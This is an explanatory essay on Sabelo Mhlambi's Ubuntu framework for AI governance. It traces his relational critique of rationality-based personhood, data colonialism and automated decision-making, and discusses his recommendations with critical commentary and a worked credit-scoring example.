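# Sabelo Mhlambi's Ubuntu framework for AI governance

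## Mhlambi, his 2020 paper and the meaning of Ubuntu

Sabelo Mhlambi is a computer scientist who writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), he argues that AI inherits from Western philosophy the mistaken idea that the individual capacity to reason makes someone a person. He instead draws on Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African moral philosophy which holds that people become persons through their relations with others. On this view, the harms of AI are essentially violations of those relations.

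Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy published the work in July 2020 as a discussion paper. The abstract opens by asking what the measure of personhood is and what it means for a machine to show human-like abilities, but the paper's main target is narrower. Another Harvard institute, the Berkman Klein Center, says in its notice of the paper, *From Rationality to Relationality*, that Mhlambi focuses on automated decision-making systems (ADMS), meaning software that makes or guides decisions about people. In a February 2021 interview, BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, his examples included programs that advise judges on sentencing, programs that rate job applicants' résumés, and the credit scores that lenders use. ChatGPT appeared more than two years after the paper, so applying the paper's argument to chatbots extends it beyond the systems Mhlambi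 mainly had in view.

### Career

ITWeb, a South African technology news site, describes Mhlambi as the child of South African-Zimbabwean parents and a speaker of isiZulu and northern isiNdebele. The two languages are closely related, and both have the word *ubuntu*. When the profile was published, he had lived in the United States for twenty years and worked in software for ten.

From 2018 to 2020 he was a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at the Carr Center. He also held a fellowship at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where he developed the Ubuntu argument in public before the paper came out. In August 2019 he told the world congress of the international library federation IFLA that social harmony depends on cooperation, and that society needs standards for machines that take over human actions (Berkman Klein Center, *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention*,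 2019). In a May 2020 interview he conceded that building AI by consensus "is always going to be slow", and added, "But that's fine" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). By February 2021 BU Today listed him as a former Carr fellow and a Berkman Klein affiliate, though a Rutgers University (2021) notice for a talk that month still listed both fellowships as current.

Alongside his research, Mhlambi started Bantucracy, a technology and policy company built around Ubuntu ethics, and Bhala, a language software venture whose name means "write" in isiZulu. In January 2021 he released a free spellchecker and an Android keyboard for six Bantu languages. About 150 million people use these languages, according to the news item *Bantu language spellchecker, Android keyboard launched*. He told ITWeb that large technology firms had neglected such tools because they saw no commercial value in African languages.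 He had paid for Bhala himself and promised never to commercialise its users' data.

Mhlambi became a practitioner fellow at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab in 2021. According to Stanford CCSRE's *Sabelo Mhlambi*, his project there was to strengthen AI ethics frameworks, AI policy and digital infrastructure in sub-Saharan Africa. In this period he became an advocate of decolonial AI, a movement that traces harms of AI to the legacy of colonial rule and wants to change who decides what gets built, and for whom. He and other scholars drafted the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, spelled that way because the drafters wanted room for many positions. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quotes the Manyfesto's aim of letting marginalised groups "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures."

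Mhlambi later moved towards business and government. TechCongress' *Sabelo Mhlambi* mentions a financial technology start-up for emerging markets, which the accelerator Techstars backed in 2022, and a newer interest in large language models, including the risk that they help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He joined the January 2025 group of TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress for a fixed term. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists him with the minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee, working on intellectual property and antitrust. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) lists five fellows from the group who took permanent congressional jobs. He is not on that list, and it is unclear what he has done since.

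His most recent work on Ubuntu and AI appears to be *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), which he wrote with the philosopher Simona Tiribelli. Many AI ethics guidelines for developers include respect for people's autonomy as a principle. Mhlambi and Tiribelli object that the principle, as usually stated, misses harms that stem from colonisation and fall hardest on people who are already marginalised. They propose relational autonomy instead, the idea that a person's capacity for self-direction depends on social relations and conditions as well as individual choice. Tiribelli has continued this theme in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* (2026), which discusses Indigenous ideas of personhood and identity and lists her as its only author.

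### What Ubuntu means

Explanations of Ubuntu usually begin with the isiZulu maxim *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons." It sounds circular in English, but the Zulu word *umuntu* can mean either a human being or someone who has human feelings and behaves as a human being should. The maxim is usually read as using both senses to say that a human being becomes a person in the full, moral sense through other people.

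Mhlambi writes the words with hyphens, *umu-Ntu ngumu-Ntu nga ba-Ntu*, to show the stem they share. In linguistic terms, the prefix *ubu-* forms abstract nouns, like "-ness" and "-hood" in English, and *-ntu* is the stem in *umuntu* (person) and *abantu* (people). *Ubuntu* therefore means "humanness" or "personhood". Mhlambi gives the parts a broader meaning. In his reading, which Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* quotes, *ubu* stands for "a state of being and becoming", and *ntu* for continuously being or becoming a person "oriented towards cosmic unity and creative purpose." He gave BU Today a simpler explanation, that Ubuntu literally means "becoming a person."

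Mhlambi's account of Ubuntu emphasizes becoming a person. Wright (2020), in his *Research summary* of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that personhood on this account is a state that people maintain through their conduct towards the community, whereas rationality would be a quality they simply have. Philosophers dispute whether people can earn and lose personhood in this way.

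Proverbs are better evidence than etymology of how people have used the idea of ubuntu, since many languages build abstract nouns from a prefix or suffix without committing their speakers to any view of the person. Mhlambi cites the proverb *wadlula ngendl'isakhiwa kayibeka qaza*, which Accel AI repeats. It describes a man who walked past others building a hut and never stopped to tie a knot. Builders of the old Zulu grass hut lashed its frame and thatch together by hand, so tying a single knot was about the smallest help a passer-by could give. The man did nothing wrong under a morality that only forbids harm, but Zulu speakers count this among their sayings about people who lack ubuntu. Mhlambi applies a similar standard to technology companies, which, he told BU Today, "do not exist in isolation" and have an indispensable duty to the community around them.

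That is the core of what Mhlambi calls relational personhood. These relations are with other people, the community, nature and, in Accel AI's account of the paper, the spiritual. In the same account, accepting that people depend on one another also means recognising what is distinct about each of them. Wright adds that people remain free to act well or badly. Mhlambi thus presents Ubuntu as a claim about how individuals become fully human, and only indirectly as a claim that the group outranks them.

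### From proverb to public philosophy

Ubuntu has no founding text. For most of its history people passed the idea on through speech and custom, and they began writing about it as a philosophy only recently. Bantu languages across central, eastern and southern Africa have related words for it, including *hunhu* in Shona, *botho* in Sesotho and Setswana, and *utu* in Swahili.

In 1980, the year Zimbabwe became independent, Stanlake and Tommie Marie Samkange published *Hunhuism or Ubuntuism*, which offered Ubuntu as an indigenous political philosophy for the new state. South Africa took up the idea later, as apartheid ended. Both countries needed home-grown philosophies to move forward, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa*. In allAfrica's *Could AI Create a New Form of Inequality in South Africa?* (2026), Rennie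 Naidoo argues that Ubuntu matters so much in South African debates about social life because apartheid not only separated people by law but also governed whom society recognised as fully human. Ubuntu answers that history directly, since it holds that people owe their humanity to one another.

The word entered South African law through the interim constitution of 1993, which ended with a call for reconciliation that included the phrase "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation". In 1995 several judges of the new Constitutional Court cited ubuntu when the court struck down the death penalty. Parliament repeated the constitution's phrase that year in the act that created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

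The commission began work in 1996 under the Anglican archbishop Desmond Tutu. Victims of gross human rights violations gave it statements, and some testified at public hearings. Perpetrators could also testify, and could apply for amnesty if they disclosed the whole truth about crimes they had committed for political ends. Tutu defended this conditional amnesty by appealing to Ubuntu and to his Christian belief that God made every person in his own image. He reasoned that if my humanity depends on yours, then the torturer damaged his own humanity along with his victim's. A settlement therefore has to restore both of them to the community, which punishment alone could not do.

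Some victims' families disagreed. Amnesty shielded the perpetrator from civil claims as well as from prosecution, and relatives of Steve Biko and other murdered activists challenged it in the Constitutional Court in 1996 and lost. The case is relevant when Ubuntu is proposed as a standard for technology, because it shows how an appeal to social harmony can deny legal redress to a person with a grievance.

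### A family of views

Philosophers do not all mean the same thing by Ubuntu. Three who write about it come up often in work on AI.

Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher, treats Ubuntu first as a theory of reality and then as a theory of conduct. He too splits the word in two, taking *ubu-* as being in general and *-ntu* as the point where being takes concrete form. He sees the universe as a constant flow in which nothing exists alone. Mhlambi's ideas of becoming and cosmic unity are close to Ramose's view.

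Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher who taught in the United States, wrote about African traditional thought in general. He started from the Kenyan scholar John Mbiti's formula "I am because we are" and argued in 1984 that personhood comes in degrees. In his view, a newborn is human but not yet fully a person. People grow into personhood as they take on obligations to the community, and they can fail to do so.

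Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who has spent much of his career in South Africa, wants a principle precise enough to compare with utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. In his version, an act is right when it honours relationships in which people share a way of life and care for one another's good. He argues that people have dignity because they are capable of such relationships, whether or not they have lived up to that capacity.

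A wrongdoer or an outcast keeps full dignity on Metz's account, but it is harder to say what standing such a person has on Menkiti's. So when Mhlambi writes that an automated system violates Ubuntu, the charge depends partly on which conception of Ubuntu he means.

### Three terms from the critique of the data economy

Mhlambi combines this philosophy with a critique of colonialism and the technology industry. The critique uses the term *coloniality* for the persistence of colonial patterns of power, economy and knowledge after formal colonial rule has ended. The term comes from Latin American thought, above all from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. Wright (2022), in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, summarised a Stanford talk in which Mhlambi noted that Latin American writers use it chiefly for ways of being, knowing and seeing the world. His own examples were economic. He cited Kwame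 Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, and the Zimbabwean nationalist Joshua Nkomo, who both held that political independence was incomplete without economic independence.

*Data colonialism* is the taking of data from people and communities in ways that, its critics say, repeat the colonial extraction of resources. In his Stanford talk, Mhlambi compared foreign corporations to colonial powers that took a territory's wealth and left its people worse off. He argued that these corporations take more than they give, and then expect systems they designed at home to suit everyone else.

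*Surveillance capitalism*, a term popularised by the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, is a business model that records people's behaviour in order to predict and influence it for profit. For example, a platform might track what people read, where they go and whom they talk to, then sell advertisers the chance to steer what they do next. According to Wright's summary of the 2020 paper, Mhlambi traces both surveillance capitalism and data colonialism to a human decision to focus on the individual, whom the data then represent as separate from any community.

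## His case against rationality as the measure of a person

Mhlambi calls the view he attacks rationality as personhood, and his case against it is mainly historical. Set out as premises, the argument in the abstract of his 2020 paper and in his interviews runs as follows:

1. Western philosophy traditionally made reason the essence of personhood.
2. Europeans and Americans used that standard to deny full personhood to Africans, indigenous peoples and women.
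3. The standard also shaped Western markets, politics and social hierarchies. Free markets rested on forced colonial ones, colonial powers imposed individualism abroad, and racism and sexism became institutions.
4. Those markets, politics and hierarchies shape the data that AI systems learn from, how people design the systems and what they use them for.
5. AI therefore reproduces the old exclusions. Because machines seem rational, people fail to notice that the output copies discriminatory patterns.

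The history behind the opening steps is well documented. *The Ubuntu Way*, an article on health research, traces the idea of the human being as a rational animal from Aristotle through Boethius to Thomas Aquinas. Aristotle also held that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate. For the colonial period, Mhlambi draws on the Nigerian-born philosopher Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze. Eze's 1997 anthology includes his own essay on Kant's lectures, in which Kant ranked races by their talents. Mhlambi, as quoted by Accel AI, calls this record "the weaponization of rationality veiled as moral benevolence."

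He connects the history to AI in two ways. First, he holds that technology reproduces the society that makes it. "Technology will only replicate who we are," he said in Berkman Klein Center's *The Quest For Inclusive & Ethical Technology* (2019). Second, he places AI in a long effort to build a rational, autonomous machine. According to Centre for Ethics, University of Toronto's *The Moral Limitations of Rationality* (2020), the notice for a talk he gave in February 2020, he traces that ambition from Ramon Llull, a medieval Majorcan who devised rotating paper wheels for combining concepts, to Alan Turing's "thinking machines".

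The social route is more convincing, but it hardly needs a theory of personhood. Lending records from a society that ranked people by caste or religion would train a model to discriminate just as well. The idea of the rational person matters more in the last step, where it helps explain why people trust the output.

### The claim about formal systems

Mhlambi also makes a logical claim that doesn't depend on history: "Rationality is thus a product of relationality." Accel AI quotes him as reasoning that rationality comes from several interconnected, consistent formal systems rather than from one. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, with rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation.

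The nearest result in logic is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931. It shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms. A stronger system sometimes can prove it, as standard set theory does for the usual axioms of arithmetic. If people resemble formal systems, nobody can fully vouch for their own reasoning, and everyone needs others to check it.

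The claim depends on that "if", so it is an analogy and not an argument. The analogy is also imperfect, because set theory can prove that arithmetic is consistent but not the reverse, whereas in Ubuntu people make one another persons. Nor does connecting consistent systems guarantee a rational result. Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel to a line through a given point, and hyperbolic geometry allows many. Each is as consistent as the other, but combining their axioms produces a contradiction.

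A plainer argument would serve Mhlambi better. Children learn from other people how to give reasons, and adults find many of their mistakes because someone objects. The notice from the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics includes a version of this argument, that reasoning without the context that comes from knowing others leads to discrimination. This is a fair case that people reason well only with others' help. It does not follow that relationships, rather than reason, make someone a person, because the ability to reason could come from other people and still be what makes someone a person.

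Mhlambi's appeal to consistency also separates him from some other writers on Ubuntu. Qusthan Firdaus argues that Ubuntu's relational idea of identity undermines classical logic, including the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Mhlambi could hardly reject that rule, because his main charge against Western thinkers is that they contradicted themselves.

### Does misuse refute the standard?

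Mhlambi made his case most directly to BU Today in 2021. He granted that the scientific revolution had brought benefits, but argued that rationality as personhood was "flawed from the start by irrationality". Americans, he said, proclaimed liberty while keeping slaves, and Europeans praised free markets while sustaining them with forced ones in Africa and Asia, where people lost their livelihoods and had to join an economy that others had designed for their own benefit. In southern Africa, for example, colonial governments imposed hut taxes, payable in cash for each dwelling, which pushed farming families to send men to work for wages in mines and on settlers' land.

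A defender of the standard can accept all of this history. Mhlambi himself said that Europeans used the idea of the rational European to deny that Africans and indigenous people were rational. That denial was false, but a standard is not wrong because people lied or erred when they applied it. Some of the best-known opponents of exclusion appealed to reason. When Spanish scholars debated the conquest of the Americas at Valladolid in 1550, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's idea of natural slavery to justify it, and Bartolomé de las Casas replied that the indigenous peoples were plainly rational. Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that women deserved education and rights because they, too, had reason.

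One reply is that any test of reason needs examiners, who will be people already counted as persons, so their bias is predictable. But relational personhood needs judges too. According to Wright's summary of the paper, someone who harms the community can lose personhood and later regain it, and somebody has to decide when each has happened.

A better reply does not depend on colonial history. Even if people applied the rationality standard honestly, it would exclude newborn babies and people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia, whom almost everyone regards as persons. Defenders can say that belonging to a rational species or having the potential to reason is enough, but then they no longer rely on the individual's capacity. This argument counts against the standard itself, whereas the misuse Mhlambi documents shows that the standard is dangerous when powerful people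 apply it.

### Oracles, religion, reason and AI

In Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), Mhlambi added that people in every period orient their lives around some respected source of truth. Greeks consulted oracles about going to war. Europeans later justified colonisation as God's will, and when philosophy moved away from religion, they used rationality to justify who should rule and who should own what. AI now plays a similar part. An employer or lender can point to the system's output as the reason for turning someone down, which "almost frees us from responsibility." He thinks AI lends itself to this because it works at scale, it automates decisions, and people believe its answers are rational.

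The sequence is too neat as history, since the Valladolid debaters used scripture and Aristotle together. It works better as a description of how people shift responsibility, in which case the quality of the oracle does not matter.

In the interview, Mhlambi also said that colonisation was a financial decision and that racism arose afterwards to justify greed. This complicates his 2020 claim that rationality as personhood shaped Western economic structures. Both claims can be true, because a justification that people accept helps sustain an arrangement that profit created. But if the profit motive came first, a new idea of the person would leave it in place, and changing who owns and funds AI would probably matter more.

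### Why he thinks better data cannot cure the harm

Mhlambi told Stanford HAI that "having more data doesn't solve anything," though many engineers respond to biased output by looking for better data. Even a large and very precise dataset, he said, represents society as it is. People with biases produce the data, and people decide what to collect and what to use it for. Before that, designers choose which problems deserve a system and investors choose which systems to fund.

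*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical case that supports Mhlambi. A bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. The algorithm predicts repayment accurately but still adds to racial inequality in wealth. The article acknowledges that some people would not call the algorithm biased. Either way, more data about the applicants would not correct the injustice.

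Criminal justice has a related problem. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 25 out of 100 in another. A risk score catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 20%, but only 5 of 75 in the second, or about 7%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can equalize all three measures across them. Larger samples do not remove the conflict. The recorded rates may also be skewed, because they usually count arrests, which depend partly on where police look.

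But Mhlambi's conclusion is too strong if taken literally. Tiribelli's *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023) discusses an algorithm that many US hospitals used to choose patients for special care. It used past medical spending as a proxy for need, and spending had been lower for Black patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Better measurement helped a great deal in this case, but someone first had to question what the system was predicting, because collecting more spending records would have entrenched the mistake.

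A dataset also doesn't have to mirror society. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on machine learning in radiology, argues that some biases make care more equitable, and that an algorithm with no technical bias is still unjust if its purpose undermines patients' equal dignity. *Precision justice* discusses the work of the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who wants tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk instead of how risky each individual is. Such tools would still need data, but about the hospital or the court. Mhlambi's claim is sound if it means that we cannot determine from data what a system should be for.

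### Autonomy in AI ethics

In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), published in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli apply the critique to AI ethics itself. They argue that the autonomy developers are expected to respect under ethical guidelines is rational self-determination, a mainly liberal idea from Western philosophy. In this view, an individual weighs the options, reflects on their own reasons and chooses.

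Tiribelli supports the diagnosis with Anna Jobin and colleagues' 2019 survey of guidelines, in which autonomy appears as self-determination, human control over AI or the freedom to withdraw consent. *AI4People*, an influential framework from 2018, describes autonomy as a balance between the decisions people keep and those they hand to machines.

A hypothetical case shows what such definitions can miss. A market trader's customers all use one messaging app. When the app requests permission to analyse her contacts, she understands the terms and agrees. By the test of informed consent, she has exercised her autonomy. On a relational account, it also matters why she had no workable alternative, who wrote the terms, and whether the people in her contact list had any say. According to Mollema's *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024), Mhlambi and Tiribelli want AI design to give communities as well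 as individual users more power over what happens to them online.

Relational theorists ask about more than people's options. Tiribelli notes that oppression can also shape what people want, so that careful reflection only rationalises it. These theorists require social conditions that include recognition and support in communitarian theories and solidarity in Ubuntu.

This raises an old worry about paternalism. If oppression can taint even a considered choice, someone else may claim to know what the trader really wants. The safest answer is to use the theory to judge institutions and leave her choices alone. The theory would then support rules that let her switch apps without losing her customers, but not rules that override her consent.

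The mainstream principle may also be broader than its critics allow. *AI4People* cites a European ethics group's demand that AI leave people free to set their own standards and able to live by them. Living by one's own standards takes more than signing a consent form, but the demand does not specify the social conditions it requires. Mhlambi and Tiribelli want to add those conditions.

### Birhane's parallel argument

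Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, made a similar case in *Algorithmic Injustice* in February 2021, seven months after Mhlambi's paper. Like him, she blames a Western preoccupation with rationality, which she says gives algorithms a "veneer of objectivity", and calls for a move from rational to relational thinking. In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), she describes relational ethics as grounding ideas such as fairness, bias and justice in context and history.

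Mhlambi starts from Ubuntu's account of what a person is. Birhane is more concerned with how researchers come to know things, and her case depends less than his on any one theory of the person. She draws on Ubuntu, but also on Black feminism, the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin and enactive cognitive science, which studies the mind as something living bodies do in their surroundings. She advises researchers to start with the people a system harms most, and to understand a pattern before predicting from it. She shares Mhlambi's doubts about technical fixes. According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, she thinks the urge to fix bias wrongly assumes a single correct answer.

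### How individualist is Western thought?

*Against Relationality* (2023) criticizes Birhane's choice of sources, pointing out that her method owes much to the Western tradition she blames. This objection fits Mhlambi less well, since his central idea comes from Ubuntu. But it also suggests that a Western tradition with so many relational ideas may not be as individualist as he says.

Writers usually contrast Descartes's "I think therefore I am" with "I am because we are", as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute does. Descartes suits this contrast better than some other Western philosophers would. Aristotle called human beings political animals as well as rational ones, and Hegel argued that people become conscious of themselves only when others recognise them. Dorothea Gädeke notes that relational thought includes African, feminist, Chinese and possibly Marxist and Christian approaches, and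 asks what, if anything, they have in common.

Some scholars read even Kant relationally. In *The Intersection Between Kantian Human Dignity and Ubuntu/Hunhu*, Felix and Shiri liken Ubuntu to the philosopher Oliver Sensen's reading, on which, they say, Kantian dignity rests on relationality and not on rationality. The likeness is weaker than it sounds, because for Sensen "dignity" in Kant expresses a relation of rank, the elevation of one thing above another, and human beings are still elevated by their freedom and reason. Kant is closer to Mhlambi in his 1786 essay on orientation in thinking, where he asks how much, and how correctly, we would think if we did not think in community with others. That is not far from saying that rationality is a product of relationality.

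Mhlambi's best reply is that he is criticising the ideas that gained power, not everything Western philosophers have written. Tiribelli makes a similar point, crediting feminist and communitarian writers with relational theories but describing them as marginal in AI ethics. Mhlambi could also borrow a defence of Birhane. *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South* argues that analytic philosophers' relational theories presume everyone involved has equal moral status, when in practice Western technology does disproportionate harm in the Global South. Kant illustrates the problem, since he praised thinking in community but ranked most of humanity below Europeans.

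The reply raises two difficulties for Mhlambi. If a relational thinker can exclude people as readily as a rationalist can, then preferring relations to reason does not settle the important question of who counts as a person. And if Western feminists already offer a relational account of autonomy, he needs a further reason to choose Ubuntu in particular. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum makes a more modest case in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that Ubuntu can supplement individualist approaches to AI ethics without having to replace them.

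## What he would require of AI

A reviewer applying Mhlambi's standard would examine how an AI system affects people's relationships as well as each person. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of his argument, the harms of automated decisions violate both relational personhood and Ubuntu's "relational model of the universe", so the standard also covers damage to nature. Wright says the standard rests on three interdependent pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity.

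Wright names the pillars without defining them. Roughly, dignity concerns how others treat each person, harmony concerns whether people can live and work together, and progress concerns whether the whole community becomes better off. Their interdependence matters most when someone proposes to sacrifice one pillar for another. Suppose a welfare office cuts fraud by having software flag every household in one poor district for inspection. Officials could weigh the savings against the harm to those households' dignity if the pillars were separate, but because they are interdependent, the savings hardly count as progress. In Ubuntu, Accel AI reports, an individual's successes and failures are equally the community's. But calling the pillars interdependent does not rank them for harder cases, in which a measure helps most people and hurts a few.

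Wright uses predictive policing as an example of damage to both sides of a relation. Software that forecasts crime from someone's records reduces that person to data points, apart from any community. The person loses dignity, and then the individual and the community both weaken without each other. Even an accurate forecast could do this, so an audit of the program's error rates would not detect the harm. If police visit a young man every week because a program rates him likely to offend, he might stop going to the youth club where officers look for him. He would then lose company that might have kept him out of trouble, and the club would lose a member.

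This description does not fit every system. Many programs forecast crime by place rather than by person. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which police began using in 2013, at first ranked people by their links to homicide victims through shared arrests. It took account of relationships, but only as evidence of risk. Mhlambi's objection therefore has to cover how police use information about relationships, as well as software that ignores them.

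### Five criticisms of automated decisions

Accel AI lists five criticisms of automated decision-making systems from the paper and calls all of them direct violations of Ubuntu. It does not match them to the pillars, but most are easy to match.

The people who design, fund and decide on AI systems exclude marginalised communities and their interests. This breaks the relation between those who build a system and those who live with it, and it particularly damages harmony, which Mhlambi thinks depends on cooperation. His criticism is more demanding because it includes funding. A benefits office might consult claimants about how software should rank them, but only someone with a say over the budget can ask whether the money should pay for more caseworkers instead.

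Bias enters through the data and through the choice of features, the facts about a person that a system takes into account. A hiring program that rewards unbroken employment, for example, penalises people for leaving work to look after a sick parent, the kind of conduct that Ubuntu praises. Wright's example of an offence against the pillars is algorithmic bias that marginalises a community. Such bias injures the dignity of those it misjudges and holds back social progress by keeping them out of work, credit or housing.

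Automated decisions also worsen existing inequalities of power. Employers have always had more power than applicants, but an applicant could at least argue with a manager. If twenty employers buy the same scoring program, all of them can reject an applicant because of one low score, and the applicant may never learn why. The relationship between an institution and the people it judges can hardly be harmonious when only the people have to explain themselves.

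His fourth criticism, which covers surveillance capitalism, is that turning people's digital selves into commodities dehumanises them. Dignity is the pillar most clearly at stake. In Wright's summary, digital surveillance takes away people's dignity by removing their privacy. A Kantian could also object to treating people as goods, but on the relational view, much personal data also has more than one subject. A record of two friends' messages describes both of them, so neither can properly sell it alone.

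A few organisations hold the resources and power needed to design and use AI systems. This centralisation mainly damages social progress, because a community that cannot build its own tools has to accept other people's priorities. Mhlambi has worked on this problem as an engineer. A 2021 Rutgers University notice lists his projects on web platforms that decentralise data and on networks that work offline.

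Centralisation also connects Mhlambi's framework to data colonialism. Wright reports his comparison with Britain, whose industrial revolution created a need for new markets. Colonisers created demand for technology in southern Africa and justified it as progress. Companies now look for new data to feed their algorithms and justify it in the name of computing. The analogy is loose, because a settler who takes a farmer's land leaves the farmer without it, whereas copying data leaves the original in place. People whose data is copied lose a share of the profit and some control over how others see them. Mollema considers another objection, that data colonialism lacks the physical violence of historical colonialism. He replies that governments use AI to locate, classify and imprison people, which is a good answer for police and military systems but a weaker one for advertising.

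### What he recommends

According to Accel AI, the paper makes eight recommendations. In one, Mhlambi wants the most disenfranchised people to participate from the start of creating a technology, when they can still change its purpose or stop it. He accepts that consensus takes time because, as he said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), the focus should be on "the dignity of all people affected".

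A delay is easier to accept for a sentencing program than for one that detects disease outbreaks, where people may die in the meantime. Mollema also cites warnings from Birhane and colleagues that industry can co-opt participation, that it cannot replace democratic decisions, and that taking part is not the same as being included. Inviting people to a workshop would technically satisfy Mhlambi's recommendation without giving anyone the power to refuse.

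Three of Mhlambi's recommendations concern control of data. He wants the data behind automated systems to serve the public good, and he wants data to be publicly available, with protection for privacy and social wellbeing. He also wants the law or the platforms to treat community data as intellectual property, which a community could license to an online platform and later withdraw. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, already does something similar by holding speech recordings on its community's behalf and licensing them only for uses that benefit Māori.

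The property proposal is his most concrete, and it raises several problems. A company can delete a recording from its servers, but the recording's influence remains in any model trained on it unless the company retrains the model without it or finds a reliable way to remove that influence. No one can effectively withdraw data that is already public, so each community would have to choose between openness and control for each dataset. The proposal is also somewhat at odds with his complaint about commodities, because a licence sells access. He could answer that ownership includes the right to refuse a sale, which people do not have when a platform collects their data.

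Mhlambi also recommends that users be able to shape directly what recommendation algorithms show them, and that technology companies tailor recommendations to agreed social ideals based on dignity and social cohesion. These goals can conflict when, for example, a user wants a feed full of contempt for a neighbouring ethnic group, since the social ideals would count against supplying it. Much depends on who has to agree on those ideals, which the recommendation leaves open.

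Mhlambi wants funding and technical training for the most disenfranchised. This would make their participation more useful, because people are harder to ignore when they can build a system as well as comment on it.

The remaining recommendation is to address the climate damage from the cloud computing that many automated systems rely on. It follows from including nature in the relationships that make someone a person, but it sets no limit on energy use or emissions. It probably matters more now than it did for the systems he was considering, since a large language model uses far more energy than a program that scores loans.

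### An illustration: credit scoring

These ideas matter in practice only if they change some ethical judgments. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that writers on AI often invoke Ubuntu to affirm values such as care and harmony without showing how it changes ethical analysis or decisions. A hypothetical case can test whether Mhlambi's version changes either.

Suppose a foreign firm offers small loans by phone in an African country. Its software scores applicants on their income, past payments and the people they call. The firm has found that applicants whose frequent contacts have defaulted are more likely to default, perhaps because relatives ask them for money, so the software deducts 5 points for each frequent contact who has defaulted. A nurse starts with 600 points and has four such contacts, which lowers her score to 580. The firm requires at least 585,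 so it turns her down.

A conventional review would check for individual consent, accuracy and non-discrimination. The system would pass if all the applicants and their contacts understood how the firm would use their data and agreed to it, the scores predicted repayment well, and the error rates were the same for men and women and for every ethnic group.

A reviewer applying Mhlambi's standard would also ask how the score affects the nurse's relationships. If she stops phoning two of the four contacts, her score rises to 590 and she gets the loan. The software rewards her for dropping relatives when they are short of money, which is when Ubuntu most expects her to help. Across thousands of borrowers, that would weaken the families and friendships that people rely on for help. The system fails on social harmony, even though everyone consented and the predictions were sound.

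The remedy would be to take contacts out of the score. If defaults then rose from 5 to 6 in every 100 loans of $100, and the firm recovered nothing from defaulters, it would lose another $100, which it could cover by charging each of the 100 borrowers about a dollar more. A conventional reviewer has no obvious reason to ask careful borrowers to pay that dollar. On Mhlambi's view, careful borrowers should share the expense because they too depend on a community in which people can afford to help each other.

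His standard would raise further questions about the firm itself. Did borrowers help decide what the system should reward? Can local lenders learn from the repayment data, as the foreign firm can? Does any of the income go toward training local engineers? The firm could answer no to all of these and still pass the conventional review.

The two reviews would often agree. Both would reject a score that misjudged speakers of a minority language, and a conventional reviewer would also object to using contacts who had not consented. Failing Mhlambi's standard does not mean that the firm should leave the country. If the only other lender charges three times as much, expelling the firm could set back social progress, so a reviewer would have to compare the system with what people would have without it.

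A relational standard might also permit data sharing that an individual consent standard would forbid. For example, a village savings club might vote, over one member's objection, to share its members' repayment records with a local cooperative so that everyone can borrow more cheaply. A reviewer who relies on individual consent would leave her records out. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* describes Ubuntu as favouring transparency towards members of the group over individual privacy, while requiring stronger protection of the group's privacy. On that view, the club might be allowed to include her records. Mhlambi's position is less clear, because he also treats the loss of privacy as an injury to dignity.

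### Towards economic independence

By 2022 Mhlambi was talking less about what makes someone a person and more about who owns the technology. His Stanford HAI interview begins with what the leaders of newly independent African countries called neo-colonialism. Foreign corporations invested in those countries, extracted their resources and sold finished goods back to them, leaving them with economies built on unskilled labour. He argues that Facebook, Amazon and Google continue the pattern by keeping people dependent on their products and internet infrastructure. His 2020 paper had already criticised centralised resources and colonial markets, so only his emphasis had changed.

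Under Mhlambi's framework, a reviewer should look beyond the software to the choices of problem and funding that came before it. In the credit example, the deduction for contacts would be a late and fairly small decision. Mhlambi says the earlier choices fall largely to Western-educated engineers and Silicon Valley investors, an arrangement he calls "economic colonialism in a new guise." A foreign firm could remove every unfair feature from its software and leave that arrangement unchanged.

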